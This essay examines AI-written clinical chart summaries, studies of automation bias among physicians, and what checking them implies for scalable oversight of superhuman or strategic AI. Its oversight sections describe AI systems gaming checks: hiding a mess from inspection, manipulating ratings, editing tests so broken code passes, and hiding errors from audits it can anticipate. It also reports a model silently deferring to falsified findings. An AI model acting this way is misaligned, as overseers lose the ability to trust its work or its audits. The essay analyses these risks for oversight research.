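# How far checking clinical summaries informs the oversight of superhuman or strategic AI

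## Checking a chart summary and overseeing a superhuman AI

Hospitals and clinics have begun to use language models, AI systems that read and produce text, to summarize patients' medical records. They expect a clinician to check the summary before relying on it. AI safety researchers work on a problem that looks similar, which they call scalable oversight. They study how people can supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are at a task. Some of them regard medicine as a good place to practise this, because clinicians already have to decide whether to accept what a model has written.

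The comparison has two weak points. A summarizer makes ordinary mistakes that aren't aimed at the person checking, and anyone with enough time can settle whether a summary is right by reading the patient's record. Neither is necessarily true of a very capable system, or of one that behaves differently when somebody is watching.

### The chart and its summary

A *chart* is the full record of a patient's care, including notes, test results, medication lists and letters. A *clinical summary* is a short text, here written by a language model, that stands in for part or all of a chart. The *checker* is the person who must decide whether to accept an AI's output, in medicine or elsewhere. A *reference* is whatever could settle whether the output is right, such as the chart for a clinical summary or the full text for a summary of a novel.

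Summaries go wrong in two main ways. A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, is a statement that the source does not support. An *omission* is something important in the source that the summary leaves out. A checker can look up a fabricated statement in the source, but an omission leaves no statement to look up. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review article, notes that a fluent summary might leave out an allergy, an earlier treatment that failed, or a relevant negative finding.

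*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a case from an online medical forum. A clinician in inpatient rehabilitation received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. It read well and listed the drugs the hospital had started, but it gave no reason for an unusual combination of painkillers or for the dose of an anticonvulsant. It also did not mention whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. The medication record already showed the drugs, so the useful part would have been the reasoning, and only a reader who knew to expect it would have looked for it. The case illustrates what an omission looks like, but a single forum post cannot establish how common such omissions are.

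The main obstacle to reading the whole chart is its length. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes available to emergency clinicians over 730,968 visits to one American academic health system. In 2006 the median visit had 5 earlier notes, or 1,735 words. In 2022 it had 359 notes and 58,662 words, which would take almost four hours to read at 250 words a minute. In nearly one visit in five, the notes were longer than *Moby Dick*. The count leaves out laboratory and radiology reports and anything written at other health systems, but it probably overstates how much there is to learn, since notes have become more repetitive.

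Emergency physicians often see three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about twenty minutes each for the interview, examination, tests, treatment and everything else. Patterson and colleagues estimate that physicians have a few minutes at most to review the chart. Outpatient clinicians have more time, but *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* cites estimates that they spend close to 80 minutes a day on chart review.

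The shortage of time that makes a summary attractive also leads many clinicians to accept it without going back to the chart. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of a summarizing tool inside one hospital group's record software, advises physicians to treat the summary as a starting point when time is short and never as a replacement for reading the chart. That is sensible, but a clinician who checks every line against the chart saves very little time. A more workable approach is to check the statements that look odd or that a decision depends on. This will catch some fabrications, but it helps much less with missing information, which the same study describes as harder to detect and as the main problem with tools of this kind.

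Official rules still leave the checking to the clinician. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and write the note. The documents repeatedly treat the AI's text as a draft until a clinician has reviewed and authenticated it. Atiku calls this a "drafting fiction" because the same documents do not define the support a clinician would need to find fabrications and omissions, or set aside time for the review. Only 13 of the 74 deal with scribes directly, and Atiku studied what the documents require, not what clinicians do. Chart summaries are probably harder to check than scribes' notes, because the clinician may never have seen the notes being summarised, whereas a clinician checking a scribe's note was in the room for the consultation.

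More time would help, though perhaps not enough. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that *automation bias* will continue to impair clinicians' judgment under pressure, even as medical schools teach more about AI. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence.

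### Where scalable oversight comes from

*Scalable oversight* covers the methods people use to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are at the task, but the term first had a narrower meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016) used it for the problem of training a system when thorough checking takes too long. For example, the user of an office-cleaning robot wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training attempt, so the trainers rely on quick signals such as visible dirt, and the robot can score just as well by hiding a mess under the rug. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) added tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, which one person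 can neither perform nor judge. Trainers then fall back on a stand-in such as user satisfaction, and a system optimized hard for satisfaction may end up keeping up false appearances or manipulating its ratings. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills relevant to the task.

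*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes people's true preferences as a function *f*: *X* → *Y* that assigns to each input the output people would want. This function is hard for people to compute and easy for the AI. Early work assumed that the AI could solve PSPACE-complete problems, the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, while the human could solve only problems in P, the class that a computer can solve in a moderate amount of time. Later work generally places *f* in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts at P and stays within PSPACE, because the human can then certify the AI's answer. The paper objects that no AI is likely to solve the worst cases of such problems. A system that appears to solve them has probably learned something about the cases that tend to occur in the world. If so, a very capable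 system could still fail on unusual inputs, and a checker who had seen only the usual ones would have little warning.

The older meaning of scalable oversight, which concerns cost, is still in use, often in medicine. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, traces the term to two problems: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some outputs are too complex to evaluate easily. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) addresses only the expense. It describes an AI coach that therapy clients used between sessions, in 352,649 conversations. The paper argues against having a clinician review every output, since people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about 30 minutes, and errors become rarer as systems improve. Instead, a separate model scores every conversation, and clinicians read those with safety events or low scores, plus a random sample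 of the rest. Reviewers found that the safety monitor was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, and the team adjusted its thresholds. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, the company behind the tool, so this is a developer's account of its own product.

A therapist could competently read any one of those conversations, but there are too many to read them all. Similarly, most doctors could write a decent chart summary themselves if they had a free afternoon.

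### Superhuman and strategic

For the purposes of checking, an AI system is *superhuman* when the checker could not do the task. It is *strategic* when it takes the check into account. A *strategic error* is one that a system produces or hides because of how it expects people to check it. A system counts as expecting a check if its output varies with information about the check, such as whether anyone will read its log. This need not imply an inner life.

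Bowman and colleagues mention the two conditions separately: models may have knowledge or capabilities that people lack, or they may be "acting intentionally to mislead us". A system can meet either condition without the other. A chess program beats every human player and makes the same moves whether or not a grandmaster is reviewing them. A coding model no better at coding than its user could still mislead that user by editing the tests so that broken code appears to pass.

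The distinction affects whether an audit's results apply to the summaries nobody checked. Suppose a hospital picks 200 of its 10,000 AI summaries at random, has doctors compare them with the charts, and finds serious errors in 6. If the errors have nothing to do with the audit, 3% is a fair estimate for the other 9,800. If the system could tell which summaries the doctors would audit, the 3% would apply only to those 200. Making the audited summaries impossible for the system to tell apart from the rest would fix this, but hiring better doctors would not.

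An intermediate case arises because developers often train models on human approval, rewarding the outputs that people rate highly. Only the errors that raters notice reduce the reward, so training can favour errors that people miss. These errors depend on the check even if the model does not anticipate it. The manipulated ratings that Christiano and colleagues worried about could arise in this way.

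### The case for medicine as practice

Karan Singhal, who leads health AI at OpenAI, argued in a February 2026 interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, titled *Universal Medical Intelligence*, that medicine is a good setting for safety research. He said that about two years earlier, much of the most ambitious safety research used toy settings or mathematics problems. Health offered "concrete grounding", with well-motivated problems, more concrete feedback for researchers and a short-term incentive to solve them. He also argued that OpenAI's health work already has to address how people can usefully judge a system that is better than they are at something, because models outperform physicians in some narrow ways and OpenAI uses physicians both to evaluate models and to supply part of the training signal.

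Singhal splits the problem in two. "Rater scaling" means getting good judgments out of people, possibly with AI help, and "value oversight" means spending a lot of computing power to train a model towards values that somebody has already specified. Clinicians who check outputs are part of rater scaling. The interview's best example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations with about 49,000 grading criteria, which more than 250 physicians helped to write. A model grades the responses, and Singhal said it did so better than the average physician in OpenAI's comparison. That is encouraging about the cost of grading, but less informative about superhuman systems, because the standard is physicians' judgment and their agreement can't show when a model knows something they don't.

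Singhal was also talking about medical answers, not chart summaries. An answer about treatment may draw on research that the physician has never read, whereas everything that belongs in a chart summary is in the chart. His argument therefore supports using medicine as practice for supervising superhuman systems, but gives much less support to using the summaries that hospitals ask clinicians to check. He has an obvious interest in claiming that OpenAI's health work helps safety, and he made the claim in an interview, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. He did not overstate it, though, and said that nobody fully understands how supervision will scale when trusted but weaker models have to align a stronger one.

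*Humanity's Next Medical Exam*, a 2025 editorial in *NEJM AI*, addresses the related problem of how medicine should evaluate systems that may surpass the doctors who examine them. AI safety researchers had already used medicine as an illustration. Bowman and colleagues took an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, with no help from clinicians or the medical literature. Clinicians mark the results only at the end. The layperson is therefore the checker and the clinician provides the reference, whereas in a hospital the clinician does the checking.

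### Two questions, six cases

Two questions do most of the work in deciding what a given case can teach about overseeing superhuman or strategic AI.

1. Does the error depend on the check?
2. Is there a reference that the checker can afford to consult?

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the information needed to judge an output may be available in principle but take more research and effort than anyone can spend. An emergency patient's chart is an example. Tools can reduce the effort. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* describes one in which a clinician clicks on a sentence of the summary to see where in the record it came from. This kind of *source link* makes it easier to verify what the summary contains but does not show what it left out. People can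 also misjudge hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time.

| Case | Does the error depend on the check? | Is there a reference the checker can afford? |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians reviewing AI drafts that contain planted errors | No; the experimenters put the errors there | Yes, the patient's record, at some cost in time |
| Chart summaries with source links | No | Yes for what the summary states; for omissions, only the whole chart |
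| Summaries of whole books | Not by design | The book exists but takes too long to read |
| Answers beyond the checker's knowledge | Usually not; in a debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, one side may have to defend a wrong answer | The experimenters have the answers and the checker does not |
| Models trained on human approval | Yes, through training | Often only for the experimenters; the checker lacks time or skill |
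| AI agents that broke their instructions in 2026 | In some incidents, it seems | Partly: logs of what the agents did, which can be very long |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, a developer may have trained a book summarizer on human ratings, in which case its errors could depend slightly on the check. The planted-error experiments are the clearest place to begin, because the experimenters know which errors they planted and can count how many the physicians missed.

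## Physicians reviewing AI drafts that contain known errors

A hospital that audits its own AI drafts has no direct way to count the errors its doctors missed, so experimenters plant known errors in the drafts. These conditions are fairly favorable to human oversight, because the errors don't depend on how the doctors check the drafts and the doctors are experts in the subject.

### Replies to patients

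More than 100 American health systems use language models to help draft replies to messages that patients send their doctors through websites called patient portals. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts in a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites went through 18 patient messages in a simulation. Each message came with an AI draft that they could edit before "sending" it, and four of the drafts contained errors.

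Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four flawed drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft unchanged. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child.

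These figures also imply that a physician's edits are poor evidence that they checked the draft. At least 13 physicians missed each error, but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited the draft and left the error in.

In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 18 said they trusted them. Since 19 had sent at least one error, at least 14 physicians both sent an error and judged the drafts safe. A hospital relying on its doctors' impressions would probably have been reassured.

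These drafts were replies to patients, not clinical summaries, which need different checks. A physician can check a misspelled drug name against the medication list in the chart, but recognising out-of-date vaccine advice takes knowledge of current guidance, and recognising signs of a clot or ketoacidosis in a patient's message takes clinical judgement. Catching most of these errors depended on the physician's own knowledge. Checking a chart summary for errors often takes less judgement but much more reading.

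The experiment also differs from ordinary use, in which clinicians can ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received in 2023 and 2024. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes the same low uptake in other live pilots and notes that nearly all drafts needed editing before clinicians sent them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and superfluous detail can leave physicians with more editing to do. Low uptake probably keeps some errors away from patients, but these studies measured how much clinicians used and changed the drafts, not how many errors remained in the messages they sent.

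### Discharge notes in Seoul

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, studied text much closer to a clinical summary. Their tool, Y-KNOT-EDN, drafts the note that an emergency department writes when a patient goes home, using a few parts of the record such as the initial emergency note and the list of prescriptions. Six emergency physicians first wrote notes for 50 past cases without help. After a one-hour break they edited the tool's drafts for the same 50 cases, and the median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

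In this study, the model made the errors itself. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found omissions in six and a fabrication in one, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the fabrication, and the least experienced physician left it in.

That is a much better result than in the simulation with patient messages, but it is hard to generalise. The physicians had already written up the same patients themselves, so they had a good chance of remembering that there was no splint. A clinician reading a summary of an unfamiliar chart has no such memory. Six physicians looking at one fabrication also can't establish how often physicians catch fabrications in general.

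Omissions are harder to score because somebody first has to decide what the note should have contained, and any good note leaves out most of the record. Song and colleagues compared the AI drafts with notes the physicians wrote unaided. They found that 21 of the 36 unaided notes (58%), one from each of six physicians for each of six omissions, left out the same item as the AI draft. They concluded that the missing items were minor and not critical to safety.

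That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it. Physicians who spend about 70 seconds on a note may leave out important things too, and in the other 15 notes a physician thought the item worth including. A better standard would be a list of essential items that independent clinicians drew up from each chart before seeing any notes. Another problem is that Song and colleagues checked the edited notes to see whether physicians had removed the fabrication, but compared the omissions only with the unaided notes. They therefore don't report how often physicians noticed and repaired an omission, which is the number that matters most for chart summaries.

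Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written. They scored the unedited drafts slightly above the edited ones for completeness (4.34 against 4.23) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38). These differences are weak evidence that editing made the notes worse, because the raters agreed only weakly about correctness and saw each draft six times. When the researchers counted only the first 50 cases that each rater scored, neither difference was statistically significant. Average scores are also an insensitive measure of safety, since deleting one invented splint from 50 notes hardly changes them.

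Elsewhere, physicians' edits have clearly helped. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned eye doctors in Kyoto either to write documents from scratch or to edit AI drafts, using six invented patient records. Seventeen physicians finished. Specialists who did not know the source of each document rated the unedited drafts lowest in quality, and in most respects they preferred the edited drafts to documents written from scratch. The doctors' department had co-developed the tool with a company. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, cites a larger effect, with human review cutting clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors may be easier to spot, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

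### Automation bias in experts

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, can lead to two kinds of mistake. In a *commission error*, a person gives up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. In an *omission error*, a person overlooks something because the machine did not flag it. This is different from an omission in a summary, which is a gap in the text, though a checker who trusts a summary with such a gap is likely to make an omission error.

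A physician who overlooks ketoacidosis in an AI draft might have overlooked it when writing alone, so a missed error isn't necessarily caused by automation bias. All the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study worked from drafts, so the experiment can't distinguish automation bias from oversights they would have made anyway.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measure of how wrong advice affects experts. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that guides follow-up. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

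| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, chose the correct category less than half the time. The two less experienced groups were right only about one time in four or five. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how worrying the image was.

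Part of this gap may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped. Dratsch and colleagues compared images with right and wrong suggestions, not reading with and without AI, so the figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. He treats the experiment as good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of the size of the effect in routine screening.

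Experience may protect more in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Because the study had so few readers, it qualifies the mammography result but doesn't overturn it.

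An experiment with breast-screening staff in Britain's National Health Service is closer to the problem of an incomplete summary. Sánchez reports that ten readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, even though the evidence was on the screen in both conditions. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. If the same thing happens with text, a clinician who reads a summary before the chart might be less likely to notice an allergy that the summary left out, even with the chart open.

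Some of this may have little to do with AI. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, which some believed came from an AI and others from a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. Language models can be swayed by advice as well. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes a small pilot with 20 radiology questions, in which models that had already answered correctly were given a false finding. The most advanced model abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding came as a statement attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. Its written explanations almost never mentioned the change. The pilot is too small to give reliable rates, and the two versions differed in more than the named source.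 Still, a hospital that used a second model to check the first could not assume that the second would keep its own correct answer.

### What planted errors can and cannot measure

Planted errors are usually more common than real ones. Four of Biro and colleagues' 18 drafts (22%) contained planted errors, as did 12 of the 40 test suggestions (30%) in the mammography experiment. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, cites a pilot that found omissions in 18% and fabrications in 11.5% of 356 notes written by AI scribes. Only 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

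This difference could push the results either way. Biro and colleagues suggest that people relax as a system becomes more reliable, and that the physicians in their study may have grown less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, an even larger share of checkers might miss errors as rare as those in the scribe pilot. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) on what appears to be the same pilot reports that clinicians signed nearly 15% of the notes without any edits. But clinicians with a real patient have a much stronger reason to be careful than participants in a simulation. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

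The samples are also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Recruiting more physicians would narrow that range, but it would not make four errors representative of all the errors a model can make. A larger study would also need to draw its errors at random from a collection of real ones.

Experimenters normally choose which errors to put in the drafts, and real errors may be less conspicuous than the ones they choose. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, for instance, describes an AI summary that changed a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe", which could influence treatment. A clinician who doubted the word could check it against the chart. Experimenters cannot plant an error that no available expert would recognise, so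 miss rates from these experiments apply only to mistakes that somebody was able to identify. For a superhuman system, mistakes that nobody can identify are the harder problem.

A hospital can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors its checkers missed. The estimate depends on the main assumption behind planting errors, which is that real errors are as hard to find as planted ones. Suppose it plants 30 errors in a batch of summaries, and the checkers find 10 of them along with 20 errors that the model made. Under this assumption, they have also found a third of the real errors, so the batch started with about 60 and still contains about 40. In general, if checkers find *p* of *P* planted errors and *r* real ones, the estimated total of real errors is *r* × *P*/*p*.

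Planting known errors in AI drafts can help estimate how many of the model's own errors physicians miss, but the estimate is only as good as the resemblance between the two kinds of error. If the model's own errors are harder to spot, the estimate is too low. It could be far too low for a system that makes strategic errors, because the system would hide its own errors but not the planted ones. A hospital would also have to remove every planted error before anyone used the summaries.

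### More time or more training

Another explanation for all these misses is that the doctors were in a hurry. If that is the whole explanation, more time would fix the problem, and the results are weak evidence of how well experts could check an AI when it mattered. Extra time might help less if automation bias is responsible.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts for automation bias. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. Both times, they did half the images under a time limit. Because the experts had first answered alone, the researchers could count the judgements that were right at first and became wrong after the AI's advice. This is a stricter measure of automation bias than counting missed errors.

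*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, an earlier report on the same experiment, found that experts abandoned 38 correct judgements (about 7% of the 560 estimates) after wrong advice and corrected 29 wrong ones after good advice. On average, their estimates were still closer to the truth with AI than without it. The 7% is not comparable with the steep drop in the mammography experiment because it is a share of all estimates, including those for which the AI gave good advice.

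The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them worse. One common way to measure reliance on advice is to ask how far a person moves towards it:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If an expert first says 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 55%, they have moved three quarters of the way towards the AI's estimate, so *w* is 0.75. On a similar scale, the overturned judgements averaged 0.58 without a time limit and 0.65 with one. Rosbach and colleagues also found that, overall, the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, and that more experienced experts relied on it less.

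Hurry therefore seems to be only part of the explanation, at least for this task. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. A pathologist estimating a percentage from one image can look at all of it within the time limit, but a clinician checking a summary against several hundred notes may never reach the passage that contradicts it. More time would probably help the clinician much more.

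The two studies of discharge documents loosely fit that view. The Seoul physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each AI draft, and their edits changed the quality ratings very little. The Kyoto doctors spent roughly six minutes on each discharge summary when they had AI help, and their edits improved the drafts. But the drafts came from different models, and the Kyoto drafts may have had more to fix.

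Wrong advice can also mislead physicians who are trained in AI and free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan, in which 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases. They could choose whether to consult a language model. For half the physicians, the model's suggestions contained serious planted errors in three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Every participant had been trained, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the effect.

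No published trial appears to have varied how long physicians have to check AI-written clinical text. A useful trial would randomly assign physicians to a few minutes or a free afternoon, and within each group to a summary with planted errors or to the chart alone. If physicians with the afternoon caught nearly everything, hospitals could reduce the problem by paying for more checking time. If, even with the afternoon, physicians given the summary missed more than those given only the chart, the summary itself would be drawing their attention away from the evidence.

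## Chart summaries with links to the source notes

When a clinician checks a summary against several hundred notes, much of the work is finding the right passage, and source links let software do most of that. Checking should be about as easy here as it is anywhere, because the links lead directly to the evidence and the errors don't depend on how anyone checks the summaries. How much the links help depends partly on the kinds of errors in the summaries.

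### How often summaries are wrong

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on notes from 100 randomly chosen visits to a San Francisco emergency department, one note per visit. The model was told to add nothing that was not in the note. Two emergency medicine residents then compared each summary with its note. They found fabrications in 42% of the summaries, omissions of clinically relevant information in 47%, and statements that contradicted the note in 10%. Some summaries had more than one of these problems, and a third had no errors.

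Most of the errors were minor. A senior emergency physician scored each one's potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke response, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. The third error was a fabrication, in which GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

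The 42% is probably higher than a hospital would see using its own notes. The hospital had removed identifying details from these notes before the research, and GPT-4 filled the gaps with guesses 15 times, including the supposed stroke. Those guesses were the most common type among the 48 fabrications that the researchers categorised. GPT-4 also invented follow-up appointments with specialists 11 times, which the missing text explains less well.

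The omissions are harder to excuse, because a typical note was only about 800 words long. GPT-4 still left out physical examination findings, such as a heart murmur, and in one case a concern about a Tylenol overdose.

Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, studied a newer model, GPT-4o, inside the record software of a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. They collected 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a physician and one by the model. Two clinicians rated every pair without knowing which summary the model had written. They rated the two versions about equally correct, the physicians' more complete and the model's more concise. Both raters trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

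The raters reported no fabrications, which looks like a large improvement on GPT-4, but they could not see the full charts. Without the full chart, a clinician can notice a statement that makes no medical sense, but an invented follow-up appointment looks normal. The raters could most easily notice an omission when the other summary in the pair included the missing item.

Two other studies collected feedback from clinicians who tried summarizing tools on real charts. The table compares all four.

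| Study | Model | How errors came to light | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residents compared 100 summaries with the notes | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |
| *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* | GPT-4 | Ten physicians commented on 147 summaries | 5 comments | 46 comments |
| *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* | Apparently GPT-4 Turbo | Clinicians left optional feedback on 444 summaries | 2.9%, including other inaccuracies | 19.3%, including summaries that were simply too short |
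| Mehri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Clinicians rated 292 summaries without the chart | None reported | 6.8% scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness |

Omissions outnumber fabrications in every row. The lower figures further down the table may reflect looser checking as much as better models. Only Williams and colleagues had people compare every summary with its source, whereas optional feedback covers only what busy clinicians happen to notice. Omissions are harder to notice than fabrications, so the bottom three rows probably undercount them in particular. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

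Error rates also depend on the unit being counted. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* cites a separate test on 450 notes that found a fabrication rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, far below the 42% and 47% figures. But if 1.47% of sentences are fabricated and errors fall independently, a 20-sentence summary has about a one in four chance of containing at least one fabrication.

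Some omissions in that study occurred because the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, and the median emergency patient in Patterson and colleagues' count had almost ten times as much text. Newer models can read far more, but that won't fix every omission, because physicians also reported items missing from notes the tool had read, such as a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant.

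### How software makes a source link

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* describes one method in enough detail to follow. The summarizing system records which note each summary sentence came from. The linking software then works as follows.

1. It splits that note into sentences.
2. An *embedding* model converts the summary sentence and every sentence in the note into lists of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists.
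3. The software scores how similar the summary sentence is to each sentence in the note.
4. It links the summary sentence to the note sentence with the highest score.
5. If that score is at least 0.70, the software classes the summary sentence as "verified". Otherwise it classes the sentence as "unverified", but the clinician can still click on it.

The score in step 3 is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

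cos(*s*, *c*) = (*s* · *c*) / (|*s*| |*c*|)

Here *s* is the list for the summary sentence and *c* is the list for a sentence in the note. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching items, and the bottom adjusts for the size of the numbers in each list. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers.

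When the clinician clicks on a summary sentence, the interface opens the note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

The developers chose the 0.70 threshold after clinicians reviewed the quality of the matches, but they say they did not formally validate it. They also did not expand abbreviations, so a correct summary sentence about "shortness of breath" may score poorly against a note that uses "SOB". A lower threshold would flag fewer correct sentences but let more bad matches through.

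Calling a high score "verified" is misleading because the score measures how similar two sentences are, not whether one supports the other. Two sentences can mention the same drug and the same reaction and differ only in a word that changes the meaning.

### From "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy"

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) give an example of that kind of difference in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. A clinician writes "possible drug reaction" in a note, but the summary has "drug allergy", which presents a tentative observation as an established condition. A later doctor might then avoid a drug that the patient could safely take.

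Suppose the note reads, "Rash on day 3 of amoxicillin, possible drug reaction. Also has a cold. Refer for allergy testing." The summary reads, "The patient has a drug allergy to amoxicillin." The software compares this with the three sentences in the note and will almost certainly match it to the first, which mentions the same drug and a reaction to it. The score could easily be above 0.70, and the software would then class a false statement as verified.

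If the clinician clicks, the link works very well. The highlighted sentence contains the word "possible", so the clinician can correct the summary within seconds, and may also notice the cold and the referral in the next two sentences. Links should be similarly useful for the heart-valve error described earlier, where a summary gave the wrong severity. The study that reported this error seems to contradict itself. In the physician's comment, the cardiology note has "severe" and the summary has "moderate", but the discussion appears to reverse them.

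Each link in this interface leads to one sentence in one note. The developers chose this to keep the display simple, and participants in their study liked it. But the link is less useful if the important evidence is somewhere else. If an allergist tested the patient six months later and found no allergy, the link would not lead to that result because it would be in another note. The matching rule also selects the sentence most similar to the claim, whereas a checker would often learn more from the sentence that most clearly contradicts it.

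The clinician also has to decide to click. Participants described checking statements that were important or unexpected, which is sensible, but a drug allergy isn't unexpected in a medical summary. A doctor has a reason to check it before prescribing amoxicillin, but not when treating a sprained ankle. Even with links, checking every sentence of a 15-sentence summary at 15 seconds per click would take almost four minutes, which is roughly all the time an emergency physician has for the whole chart.

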